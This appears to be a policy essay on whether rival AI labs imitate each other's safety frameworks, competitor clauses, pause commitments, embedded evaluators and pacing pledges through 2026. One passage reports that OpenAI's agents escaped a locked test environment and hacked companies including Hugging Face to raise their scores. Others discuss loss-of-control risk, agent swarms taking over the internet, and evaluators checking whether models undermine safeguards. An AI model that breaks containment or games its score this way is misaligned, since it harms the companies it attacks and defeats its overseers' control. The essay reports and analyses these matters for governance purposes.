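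It is also unclear whether the results changed anything. OpenAI pointed to improvements in GPT-5 on flattery, invented facts and resistance to misuse, but it had released GPT-5 three weeks before the reports came out. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, both wanted more tests of this kind. The companies called the exercise a pilot and did not commit to a second round in their reports.

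Meanwhile, Anthropic cut off another OpenAI team's access to Claude, accusing it of breaking rules against using the model to build competing products. Zaremba said this had nothing to do with the safety tests. Even so, a company that needs a rival's permission to test the rival's models could lose that permission in an unrelated dispute.

### Documents and restraint

In these episodes, labs responded to criticism mostly by publishing things. None withdrew the model its critics had complained about. The filters on Grok 4 are the main sign of a product change, and they were much less of a burden on xAI than delaying a release would have been.

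A company will resist disclosure that it thinks would harm its business too much. In December 2025, xAI sued to block a different California law that requires AI companies to reveal what data they train on. xAI called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). A judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued, The American Bazaar reported. xAI had not fought the demand for model cards this way, probably because a developer can write one without revealing much that competitors can use.

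This record is biased in two ways. Critics of Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 mostly asked for documents, so it is unsurprising that they got them. A well-supported demand for delay might have achieved more. A lab that quietly postponed a release for fear of rivals' criticism might also leave no public trace.

Published policies can still make it easier to demand restraint later. Stein-Perlman could not have shown that xAI had broken its policy if xAI had not published one. In September 2025, he could do little more than tell a reporter, but a similar violation could now lead to a fine under California's law.

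## Do labs copy each other's safeguards or each other's retreats?

Frontier safety frameworks are the best example of a safety practice that rival labs now share. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, followed by OpenAI that December, Google DeepMind in May 2024 and Meta in February 2025. xAI released a draft that same month and a finished version in August. By October 2025 thirteen organisations had a framework, according to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI policy brief by Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025).

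The order of these dates is consistent with labs copying Anthropic, but also with labs supplying frameworks that governments had asked for.

### Imitation or a deadline?

OpenAI is the lab most likely to have copied Anthropic. It published its policy three months after Anthropic did, before any joint promise required it to. But the British government was also asking labs for such policies that autumn, ahead of its AI safety summit in November. Anthropic submitted a version of its own policy to that government, titled *Responsible Capability Scaling*.

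The case that Google copied Anthropic is weaker. Google DeepMind published its framework on 17 May 2024, eight months after Anthropic's and four days before the Seoul summit opened. Anthropic nonetheless counts it among the labs that adopted similar frameworks within a few months of its own.

The companies that signed up at Seoul had until the next summit, in Paris the following February, to publish their frameworks. They agreed to set their own thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI had all signed, and each published a framework or a draft in February 2025, Amazon on the day the summit began. They could have copied Anthropic at any time in the previous 17 months, so the deadline explains their timing better than imitation does.

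The deadline explains less about what the companies wrote. GovAI reports that many of them modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and the Seoul promise closely matched what Anthropic had already published. Anthropic may have had its greatest influence indirectly, by showing governments that a leading lab could operate under such a policy, so that officials could then ask every lab for one. If so, Anthropic's example mattered, but companies like Meta and Amazon needed a summit before they followed it.

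### What the labs copied

Most of the frameworks share a format in which extra safeguards apply once a model crosses a danger threshold, but the thresholds differ a good deal.

If a model could help a biology graduate make a dangerous pathogen, it would probably cross Anthropic's threshold, which covers models that would significantly help people with basic technical training. Meta's critical threshold applies only if the attack would not happen without "this particular model". If a rival's model could already give the graduate the same help, Meta could conclude that its own model was below the threshold. Two labs can therefore get the same test result but have different obligations under their own policies.

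Labs were also slower to copy the duty to halt development. All the Seoul signatories had accepted this duty in principle, but a third of the frameworks that METR compared set no conditions for halting.

One real safeguard seems to have spread. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on filters that block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and it reports that some other companies have since added similar ones. xAI announced its own in August. These companies may have copied Anthropic, but they may also have been responding to their own test results, since models at several labs were becoming good at virology at about the same time.

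The pattern is easier to explain by how much each measure burdens a lab than by how strongly the lab believes in it. A document takes some staff time. Filters are more expensive and annoy legitimate users, though Anthropic found the expense reasonable. A duty to stop could make a lab fall behind its rivals.

### Competitor clauses

A competitor clause in a lab's framework lets the lab take its rivals' conduct into account, or relax its own safeguards because of it. The reasoning is based on marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what already exists. If anyone can get help with a weapon from one lab's model, the argument goes, a second lab achieves little by refusing to give the same help.

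Williams and colleagues found that at least six companies' frameworks referred to rivals' models in this way, explicitly or implicitly.

| Company | When the idea appeared | What the company said |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023, broadened in October 2024 | It might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
| Google DeepMind | February 2025 | Its adoption of the measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones |
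| Meta | February 2025 | Its thresholds depend on what a model "uniquely" makes possible |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | It considers what a model adds to existing tools, including models that anyone can download |
| Amazon | February 2025 | It considers what a model adds to public research and existing tools |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | It could adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones |

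Anthropic's original clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe, and Anthropic said it would act only in consultation with governments. The 2024 version required only that a rival had crossed, or was about to cross, a threshold without equivalent protection. Google removed the sentence shown in the table in September 2025, but still said it might relax security for a model no more capable than public models with weaker security.

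OpenAI adopted its clause six months after Anthropic adopted its broader one, while Meta published its framework 17 months after Anthropic did. This is imperfect evidence that labs copy excuses faster than safeguards, because four of the six companies, including Anthropic, put some form of the idea in their first framework and so adopted the safeguard and the excuse together. Microsoft and Amazon may mostly have meant the ordinary question of whether a model is more useful to a criminal than a search engine. The labs also had a common source for the idea, since METR had suggested wording for such an "escape clause".

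OpenAI attached the most conditions. Before adjusting its safeguards, it has to:

- rigorously confirm that a rival has developed or released such a system without comparable safeguards;
- judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- admit publicly that it is making the change;
- stay more protective than the rival, and share information to show that it has.

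Anthropic's conditions were that it would acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI, including its own systems, and invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government. It justified the change by saying that it would be adding only a small amount of risk. Neither company mentioned the fear of losing customers to a less careful lab, but Williams and colleagues think that fear may be part of the explanation.

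They are sceptical of the official reasoning too. A lab would have to know how capable its rival's model is, and labs struggle to assess even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards in May 2025, it had not determined whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. A lab would also have to know how well its rival's safeguards work, but rivals keep some of them secret.

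Even a lab that knew all this could be wrong about the effect. A terrorist may not have heard of the careless rival's model, may find it hard to use, or may get further by combining two models than by using either alone. Some harms grow with the number of people exposed. If a chatbot sometimes encourages suicidal users, a second chatbot with the same fault will reach more of them. The argument fails most clearly for loss of control. If one unsafe model has a 1 percent chance of escaping human control, adding a second such model roughly doubles the chance that at least one escapes.

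Williams and colleagues point out that it is hard to imagine an airline persuading its regulator to accept lower safety standards because a competitor had killed more passengers.

### How two labs can both drift down

OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival could prevent a race to the bottom, but that depends on how well each lab can see what the other is doing.

In an example with invented numbers, two rival labs each refuse 95 of every 100 dangerous requests. Each may loosen its filters as long as it still refuses at least one more request in 100 than the other. Neither can see all of the other's safeguards, so each underestimates the other's refusals by five in 100.

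| Step | Belief | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A thinks B refuses 90 | A goes from 95 to 91 |
| 2 | B thinks A refuses 86 | B goes from 95 to 87 |
| 3 | A thinks B refuses 82 | A goes from 91 to 83 |
| 4 | B thinks A refuses 78 | B goes from 87 to 79 |

A now answers 17 of every 100 dangerous requests and B answers 21, up from five each. At every step, the lab that loosened its safeguards believed it was still the more careful of the two. With accurate information, neither could have loosened them, since A would have seen that B refused 95 of every 100. The most important condition is therefore rigorous confirmation, which is also the one labs are least able to meet. Random mistakes would do less damage, but Williams and colleagues expect labs to overrate their own safeguards and underrate their rivals'.

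Even with perfect information, labs could greatly increase the total risk from AI through small changes. Suppose that every lab allows itself any change that adds no more than 5 percent to the total. After 15 such changes, the total has more than doubled (1.05 to the fifteenth power is about 2.08), because each lab measures its own change against a baseline that earlier changes have already raised. Williams and colleagues compare this to the frog that fails to notice the water heating up. One remedy would be to measure all changes against a fixed past baseline, such as the risk from the models of 2023, so that the first 5 percent increase would use up the allowance for every lab.

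A competitor clause could in principle do some good as a threat. A lab has a reason to keep its safeguards if it knows that dropping them will lead its rivals to do the same. Matching sustains safe play in a similar way in the longer races that Han and colleagues modelled. But the companies didn't present their clauses as threats, and a lab that cares mainly about winning might be glad to see a rival's standards fall.

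### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

In the first version of its policy, Anthropic wrote that it would "pause the scaling" of its models, or delay releasing them, whenever it could not keep up with its safety procedures. In May 2025, Anthropic still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without measures to keep the risks "below acceptable levels".

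Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. The new version separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For instance, Anthropic will keep its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. But it now lists strong protection against theft by the best-equipped attackers among its recommendations for the industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" alone.

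What remains of the promise to pause depends largely on competitors.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clearly no rival is close | To delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, unless it loses its lead |
| Every rival with such a model, or about to have one, can make that strong case | To match or exceed those rivals' safety, and delay as needed until it does |
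| A rival has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

"Highly capable" is a demanding standard. It means, roughly, a model that could double the pace of AI progress.

Because the second row requires every such rival to qualify, one careless company would be enough to release Anthropic from the promise. If Anthropic had five such rivals, and each independently had an 80 percent chance of qualifying, the chance of all five qualifying would be only about 33 percent.

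GovAI notes that Anthropic's old policy was also conditional, because an escape clause let the company relax its strict safeguards if rivals fell short. Under the new policy, Anthropic starts with less demanding safeguards and will adopt stricter ones if rivals do, or if it has a clear lead. The promise to match a rival's better safeguards is new, and GovAI would like other companies to copy it.

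### Why Anthropic changed its mind

Anthropic mainly argues that a lab that pauses alone could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful lab would lose its ability to do safety research and influence others. Anthropic admitted that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. In a statement to Business Insider quoted by Firstpost, the company also cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

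GovAI describes another reason, which is that the old policy gave Anthropic a motive to decide that a model hadn't crossed a high threshold. Declaring that it had could force the company into very expensive safeguards or a pause.

GovAI's reviewers disliked the change at first but came to favor it. They reasoned that Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and actually pause, which they thought unlikely. It could keep the promise and later use the escape clause, which would tempt it to describe large increases in risk as small ones. Or it could admit that it would not pause alone, as it did. They preferred the admission, particularly because Anthropic also began publishing a list of safety goals and regular reports on the overall risk from its models, including some it has not released. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it met one of these goals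 in October 2026, almost three months early, when it finished an automated system for finding ways around its weapons filters.

Dropping the promise to pause still seriously weakens peer pressure. GovAI itself notes that a company that breaks such a promise faces a scandal, whereas one that publishes a report calling the risk unacceptable and then releases the model anyway has broken no promise. A rival or critic now has to argue that Anthropic ought to pause, when before they could hold the company to its word.

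Many people had taken the promise to be firmer than it was. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. One commenter objected that Anthropic employees had never described the old commitments to him as depending on what competitors did. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered any lab's safety promises worthless. He also asked why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic couldn't.

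Anthropic has since softened the wording. In April 2026 it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. The July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, still in force in early December, says it "would strongly consider pausing" even in situations the policy doesn't cover. Anthropic then took a similar step by stopping the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. So a lab can pause without having promised to, but its rivals can't rely on a pause that it can end at any time.

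### Weaker promises elsewhere

Rival labs were badly placed to complain about Anthropic's change, because Google and OpenAI had already made some of their own safeguards conditional on what others did. GovAI worried that other companies would treat the change as permission to weaken their promises further, without adding the reports and public goals that came with it.

By July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause development if their systems approached danger thresholds, according to reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. Axios reported that the reviewers called this "moving the goalposts" and said it had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

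The seven reviewers graded companies in six categories, relying mostly on public documents, research and news reports. They also used answers to a survey, which five of the nine companies completed; Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not reply. Under this method, companies can lose marks for secrecy as well as carelessness. The panel also included several researchers known for their concern about catastrophic AI risk. Mistral, which got a failing grade, objected that the index is unfair to companies whose models anyone can download, because their customers can add their own safety controls. None of this casts much doubt on the finding about pausing, since anyone can check it by comparing the old and new versions of a policy.

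It is harder to say who copied whom. OpenAI's and Google's competitor clauses can't be copies of Anthropic's rewrite, because they came before it, but they may have been influenced by Anthropic's clause of October 2024. All four labs also faced the same investors, the same race and a US government with little interest in regulation, so they might have retreated together even if none had been watching the others.

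The grades also show a limitation of comparing labs with each other. A lab that only wants to look better than its rivals can weaken its promises if they are weakening theirs. Anthropic came first, with a C+, in the same report that listed it among the four companies retreating. Meta, another of the four, rose from sixth place to fourth.

### Is there a race to the top?

Amodei still thinks so. In October 2026 he replied at length to Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate who had listed ways Anthropic's conduct seemed to contradict its message. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sets out Calvin's list and Amodei's.

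Calvin's list included deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and the withdrawal of the promise to pause. He also cited a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress, which would have overridden significant parts of state AI law, and the company's remark that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei answered that the spending was ordinary business and that the new policy gave Anthropic needed flexibility. He conceded that the company could have handled the bill and the remark better. His own list covered decisions that had cost Anthropic money, including its support for California's law, its strict biological filters, the delayed release of Mythos and its refusal to sell to companies based in China.

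Amodei's list is good evidence that Anthropic will make sacrifices for safety. It is weaker evidence for a race to the top, which requires rivals to follow. They did follow, at least roughly, on frameworks and filters, but nothing in the exchange shows that another lab delayed a model because Anthropic had delayed Mythos.

Customers are supposed to supply much of the pressure in this theory, and they do punish some faults quickly. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it, after users complained that it flattered them excessively. A lab that fixes this sort of problem gains an advantage, so its rivals hurry to fix it too. But flattery and invented facts spoil the product for paying customers, whereas the worst harms would fall largely on people who never bought it. Competition will therefore probably make models more reliable faster than it makes them less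 likely to cause a catastrophe.

Williams and colleagues suggest, however, that a company known for safety may earn a "trust premium" with customers, partners and recruits, and that one that moves early may have more say over future regulation. Some safety work also improves the product, since a model that reliably follows instructions is both more useful and easier to control. But a filter on virology questions mostly gives a paying biologist more refusals, and Amodei has complained that rivals use Anthropic's filters as a selling point against it.

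Peer pressure also does little to change the lab that is slowest to adopt safeguards. If nine companies in ten set a good example and the tenth ignores it, average safety improves, but one careless company can still cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's leaders have not claimed that setting an example is enough alone. They have supported laws partly because laws also apply to companies that don't want to compete on safety.

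### A letter from a former employee

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, later led a research infrastructure team, and left around the end of August 2026. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, dated 26 November and updated on 1 December, Zarkesh (2026) accepts that the company's founders were sincere but thinks the trouble comes from what their sincerity allows them to justify.

If Anthropic's staff believe that their company is more likely than its rivals to do good, they have an unselfish reason to keep it ahead. Compromises on safety then become easier to defend, because falling behind looks worse. Zarkesh thinks this explains how the company's strategy changed. At first, Anthropic was unsure whether to do research on making AI more capable. Later it aimed to stay near the frontier without advancing it, and eventually it came to see progress towards self-improving AI as desirable.

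He cites the lost promise to pause as one result. Another is that Anthropic reversed its decision to end "zero data retention", an option that lets business customers use its models without the company keeping their data. He regards both the promise and the decision as safety policies that gave way to competition.

The argument continues that if Anthropic races because its rivals can't be trusted, then evidence that they can be trusted is unwelcome. Zarkesh says he felt this himself. The more he saw competitors come to share Anthropic's concerns, the harder it was to believe that his own work had been good for the world. He now thinks Anthropic has significantly accelerated the race, and that its hostility to competitors and to China has made cooperation harder.

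He also gives the company much credit for its research, its work on regulation and recent sacrifices such as letting outside evaluators work inside it. He warns that other labs will each favour whatever rules suit their own position.

Zarkesh is a good source on how people at Anthropic reason, but a weaker one on the company's effect on the industry. He can't know how fast OpenAI and Google would have moved if Anthropic had never existed, and he offers no estimate. Still, his claim about added pressure follows fairly directly from Amodei's view that the company has to be at the frontier to have influence.

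Zarkesh adds that it is difficult to lead by example when "you have alienated the people you are trying to influence" (EconoTimes, *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs*, 2026). *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Zarkesh wants Amodei and Altman to talk to each other directly. Anthropic declined to comment on the letter.

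He may be overstating how much goodwill matters when one lab simply copies another. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI to start a competitor, yet three months after Anthropic published its framework, OpenAI published a similar one. A lab can copy a rival it dislikes if recruits, customers or a government expect it to. Goodwill matters more for promises like those in Anthropic's new policy, which depend on strong evidence about what other labs are doing, because a lab that expects the worst of its competitors will rarely find that evidence strong enough.

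## What came of the labs' September 2026 pledges to slow down?

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of competing AI companies signed a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Pacing means deliberately slowing improvements in AI's abilities so that safety work can keep up. The signatories warned that labs might soon automate AI research, and that AI could then advance faster than people could understand or control it. They also wrote that every company faced "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

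In their September 2026 pledges, the labs asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing the whole industry. They didn't ask any lab to slow down.

Senior signatories included Amodei, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta AI chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that he would like labs to start designing these mechanisms before the government got involved.

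The statement is poor evidence that staff were pressing reluctant managers, because so many executives are on the list. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed the need to slow down with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. OpenAI had revealed on 21 July that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two companies to get a better score. One was Hugging Face, which runs a website for sharing AI models. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training.

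### The pledges of 12 September

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that labs must improve their models more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer. His second was the fear that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over the entire internet.

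He proposed three steps, which did not have to happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier lab takes in embedded evaluators, outside safety testers who work inside the company with access close to an employee's. They check whether it keeps its safety commitments, and they report incidents.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
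3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, so it promised to let outsiders watch how it developed AI but not to develop it at any particular speed. Amodei explained that pacing meant taking enough time to make models safe and having outside evaluators confirm that they were, rather than halting training.

Within nine hours, the leaders of three rival labs had endorsed Anthropic's call for a slowdown, according to Axios' *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Musk wrote "Dario is right", though Berkowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that Anthropic is a major customer of Musk's data centers. Altman agreed that labs needed to pace frontier development, called embedded evaluators a great idea and said OpenAI would have them too. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google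 DeepMind, also endorsed the call.

Musk and Hassabis approved, but only Altman promised to match what Anthropic was doing. His promise, made in a social media post, had no date and no penalty for breaking it. None of the four set a limit on his company's rate of progress, so nobody could later prove that a company had broken its word by going too fast. The promise about evaluators was easier to check, because outsiders could compare "employee-like access" with the access evaluators got.

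David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, publicly dared the labs to act without waiting for the government. He had a point, since a lab needs nobody's permission to slow itself down. Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Amodei wanted a narrow antitrust waiver so that competitors could discuss safety together. Altman welcomed the idea of federal standards but said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

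### What the evaluators got

Anthropic was the first lab to deliver on its pledge. Thirty-three days after the essay, it said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR. The team's six members got company equipment, a workspace and use of internal tools on nearly the same terms as Anthropic's own risk assessors. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, but it can require them to redact some sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

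Ten days after Altman's promise, OpenAI published four areas for outsiders to assess and seven principles for them to follow. One principle was that OpenAI should have time to fix problems before the assessors published them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). On 16 November, 65 days after the promise, OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

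Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give the terms of two of these agreements. The table compares them with the terms of METR's agreement with Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risks from Anthropic's models | Whether models try to undermine safeguards in training, testing and internal use | Whether OpenAI's tests catch faults such as deception and manipulation |
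| Access | Close to that of the company's own risk team | Limited to what the assessment needs | A handful of models, selected tests and records |
| Duration | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Four months | Six weeks |
| Publication | No veto over conclusions, but some redactions | Two reports; OpenAI can ask for redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | One report, with redactions and nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |

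METR's work at OpenAI starts with a single training run, the company's largest so far using reinforcement learning, a method in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. METR can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire studies what happens inside models as they train, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers find and fix problems.

The restriction on Transluce matters because much of the danger described in the July statement would arise inside a lab, from models that the public can't use. Transluce will examine at least one such model, but only the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full findings. OpenAI also decides whether to grant any extra access. But Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

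### Did OpenAI keep Altman's promise?

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is glad that OpenAI chose credible partners when nobody was forcing it to act. But he argues that the agreements fall short of what Altman promised. OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments that labs signed later in September, and did not mention Altman's pledge. This looks to him like a retreat to a weaker commitment, though he hopes the pilot will lead to something better.

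Transluce supports him on the main point, describing its own access as "not comparable" to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. None could read Slack, where staff discuss their work. If an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This gives employees who want to report a problem discreetly good reason not to contact Apollo.

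Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. But it can tell readers that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It also told NPR that assessors could ask to speak to employees who were not on the list. The lack of standards is a fair reason to start small, though Altman's pledge had not said that OpenAI would do so. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, using broader access, which would make OpenAI's explanation more convincing.

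Anthropic's evaluators also faced limits. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to remove confidential information that could help other developers speed up. According to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*, METR was also not allowed to assess how much computing power Anthropic used to make models more capable and how much to make them safer. That comparison would be one of the most useful for checking whether a lab was letting safety work catch up.

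METR began this work on 12 August, a month before Amodei's essay and two months before Anthropic announced the new access, so later assessments may be fuller. But the conflict behind the redactions will remain. Amodei called embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any pacing commitment. Rivals are among those who most need that verification, but Anthropic most wants to keep the evidence from them. They therefore have to take METR's word for its conclusions, which they may be willing to do because METR now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI.

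In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that evaluators can stay independent. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but Karpf replies that banks admit those supervisors because the government requires it. He expects evaluators who work beside far better-paid engineers to end up applying for jobs at the company they are evaluating.

METR has shown some independence so far. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. A rival could not have discovered that from outside. Anthropic can still end the arrangement, though, so a few good reports don't settle that part of Karpf's objection.

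There is little sign that Google or SpaceXAI brought in embedded evaluators. METR lists Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon among the companies it has worked with on trial risk assessments, but not SpaceXAI. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies, including Google and SpaceX, had agreed under the White House Accord to hire outside auditors by the end of the month.

### Did anyone slow down?

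The METR assessment was also embarrassing for Amodei because METR estimated that Anthropic had been improving its models about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half. The Associated Press reported this as the main finding in *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (ABC News, 2026).

METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). The estimate comes from an index that combines scores on many tests, so it applies best to tasks with clear answers. Other ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4 (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR tentatively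 guessed that help from AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and it saw no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year.

Anthropic was almost certainly not moving slowly, but METR's estimate can't show whether it slowed down after the pledge. METR finished on 29 October, less than seven weeks after Amodei's essay. If Anthropic had been progressing at twice the old rate and had dropped back to the old rate on 12 September, its average for the year would still have been about 1.87 times the old rate, well within METR's margin of error.

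Other evidence from that autumn shows no sign of a slowdown. By November, OpenAI and Anthropic were both selling new flagship models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. That month METR reported, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), that the length of the software tasks AI could complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. But work on models released in November had probably begun well before September, which again limits what we can conclude about the pledges.

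The labs have confirmed a few cases of restraint, but most came before the pledges. Anthropic had delayed its Mythos-class models. OpenAI paused training after its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and in August it said it would slow development of Astra because of cybersecurity concerns, as Berkowitz notes. In each case, one lab acted alone because of something its own models had done or could do. These decisions are hard to reconcile with the claim that no lab can slow down alone. However, the delays lasted only months, and OpenAI was selling an updated Astra by November.

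The clearest example of restraint since the pledges is Anthropic's pause in the general release of new advanced models, which Eadicicco reported on 30 November. The pause may result from Amodei's commitment to pacing, but it restricts releases, not necessarily development. An unreleased model can still help a lab build the next one, which is the process Amodei blamed for the acceleration. Ten days before Eadicicco's report, an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. In early December, it was too soon to tell whether any rival would match the pause.

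### Amodei's second essay

By November, Amodei was asking for more to be compulsory. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law with five elements:

- requirements to assess risks;
- testing and auditing;
- embedded evaluators;
- speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors;
- pacing of the frontier more generally.

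He said Anthropic had taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily and hoped to formalize them over time. He still considered stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI couldn't be built safely.

Amodei also wanted states to be free to pass stricter safety laws in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm their carelessness causes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees with him on both. These positions partly answer Nathan Calvin's complaint about Anthropic's earlier draft bill.

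The essay also gives Amodei's most specific account of how peer pressure works. When recruits tell him they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done this, other companies "almost without fail" become "much more interested" in the practice. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

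If Amodei is right, losing recruits is a stronger informal sanction than the public record suggests, because rejected companies rarely announce why they changed a policy. However, he is defending his own company's strategy, and he calls the practice only "X", so nobody can check whether a rival adopted it. Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but worries that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic might praise a practice they care little about, and that the rejected company might then overrate its importance.

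Amodei concedes that Anthropic's lead also accelerates everyone else. In a footnote, he adds that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead. Mowshowitz uses this point against him, arguing that if a lab can set an example from second place, it has less need to push the frontier forward to have influence.

### Measuring progress by prediction error

Labs that promise to slow down need a way to measure their speed. Kahn reports that Jakub Pachocki proposed one in a blog post in late November, partly in response to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Pachocki suggested tracking perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text.

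A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss on a passage is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. If a model always gives the correct token a 1 in 8 chance, its loss is about 2.08 and its perplexity is 8. A better model that always gives it a 1 in 6 chance has a loss of about 1.79 and a perplexity of 6.

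Labs could use this to set a speed limit, for example by agreeing that their best model's loss could fall by no more than 0.1 every three months. A lab whose best model had a perplexity of 8 could then go no lower than about 7.2 in the first three months. Unlike a limit on computing power, a limit on perplexity would catch a lab that had found a way to train better models on the same chips.

OpenAI also published the record of its models' losses in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). From it, METR calculated that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Mowshowitz called the release an excellent sign. OpenAI was more open in this respect than Anthropic, which had not let METR publish the company's own assessment of its progress on fundamental algorithms.

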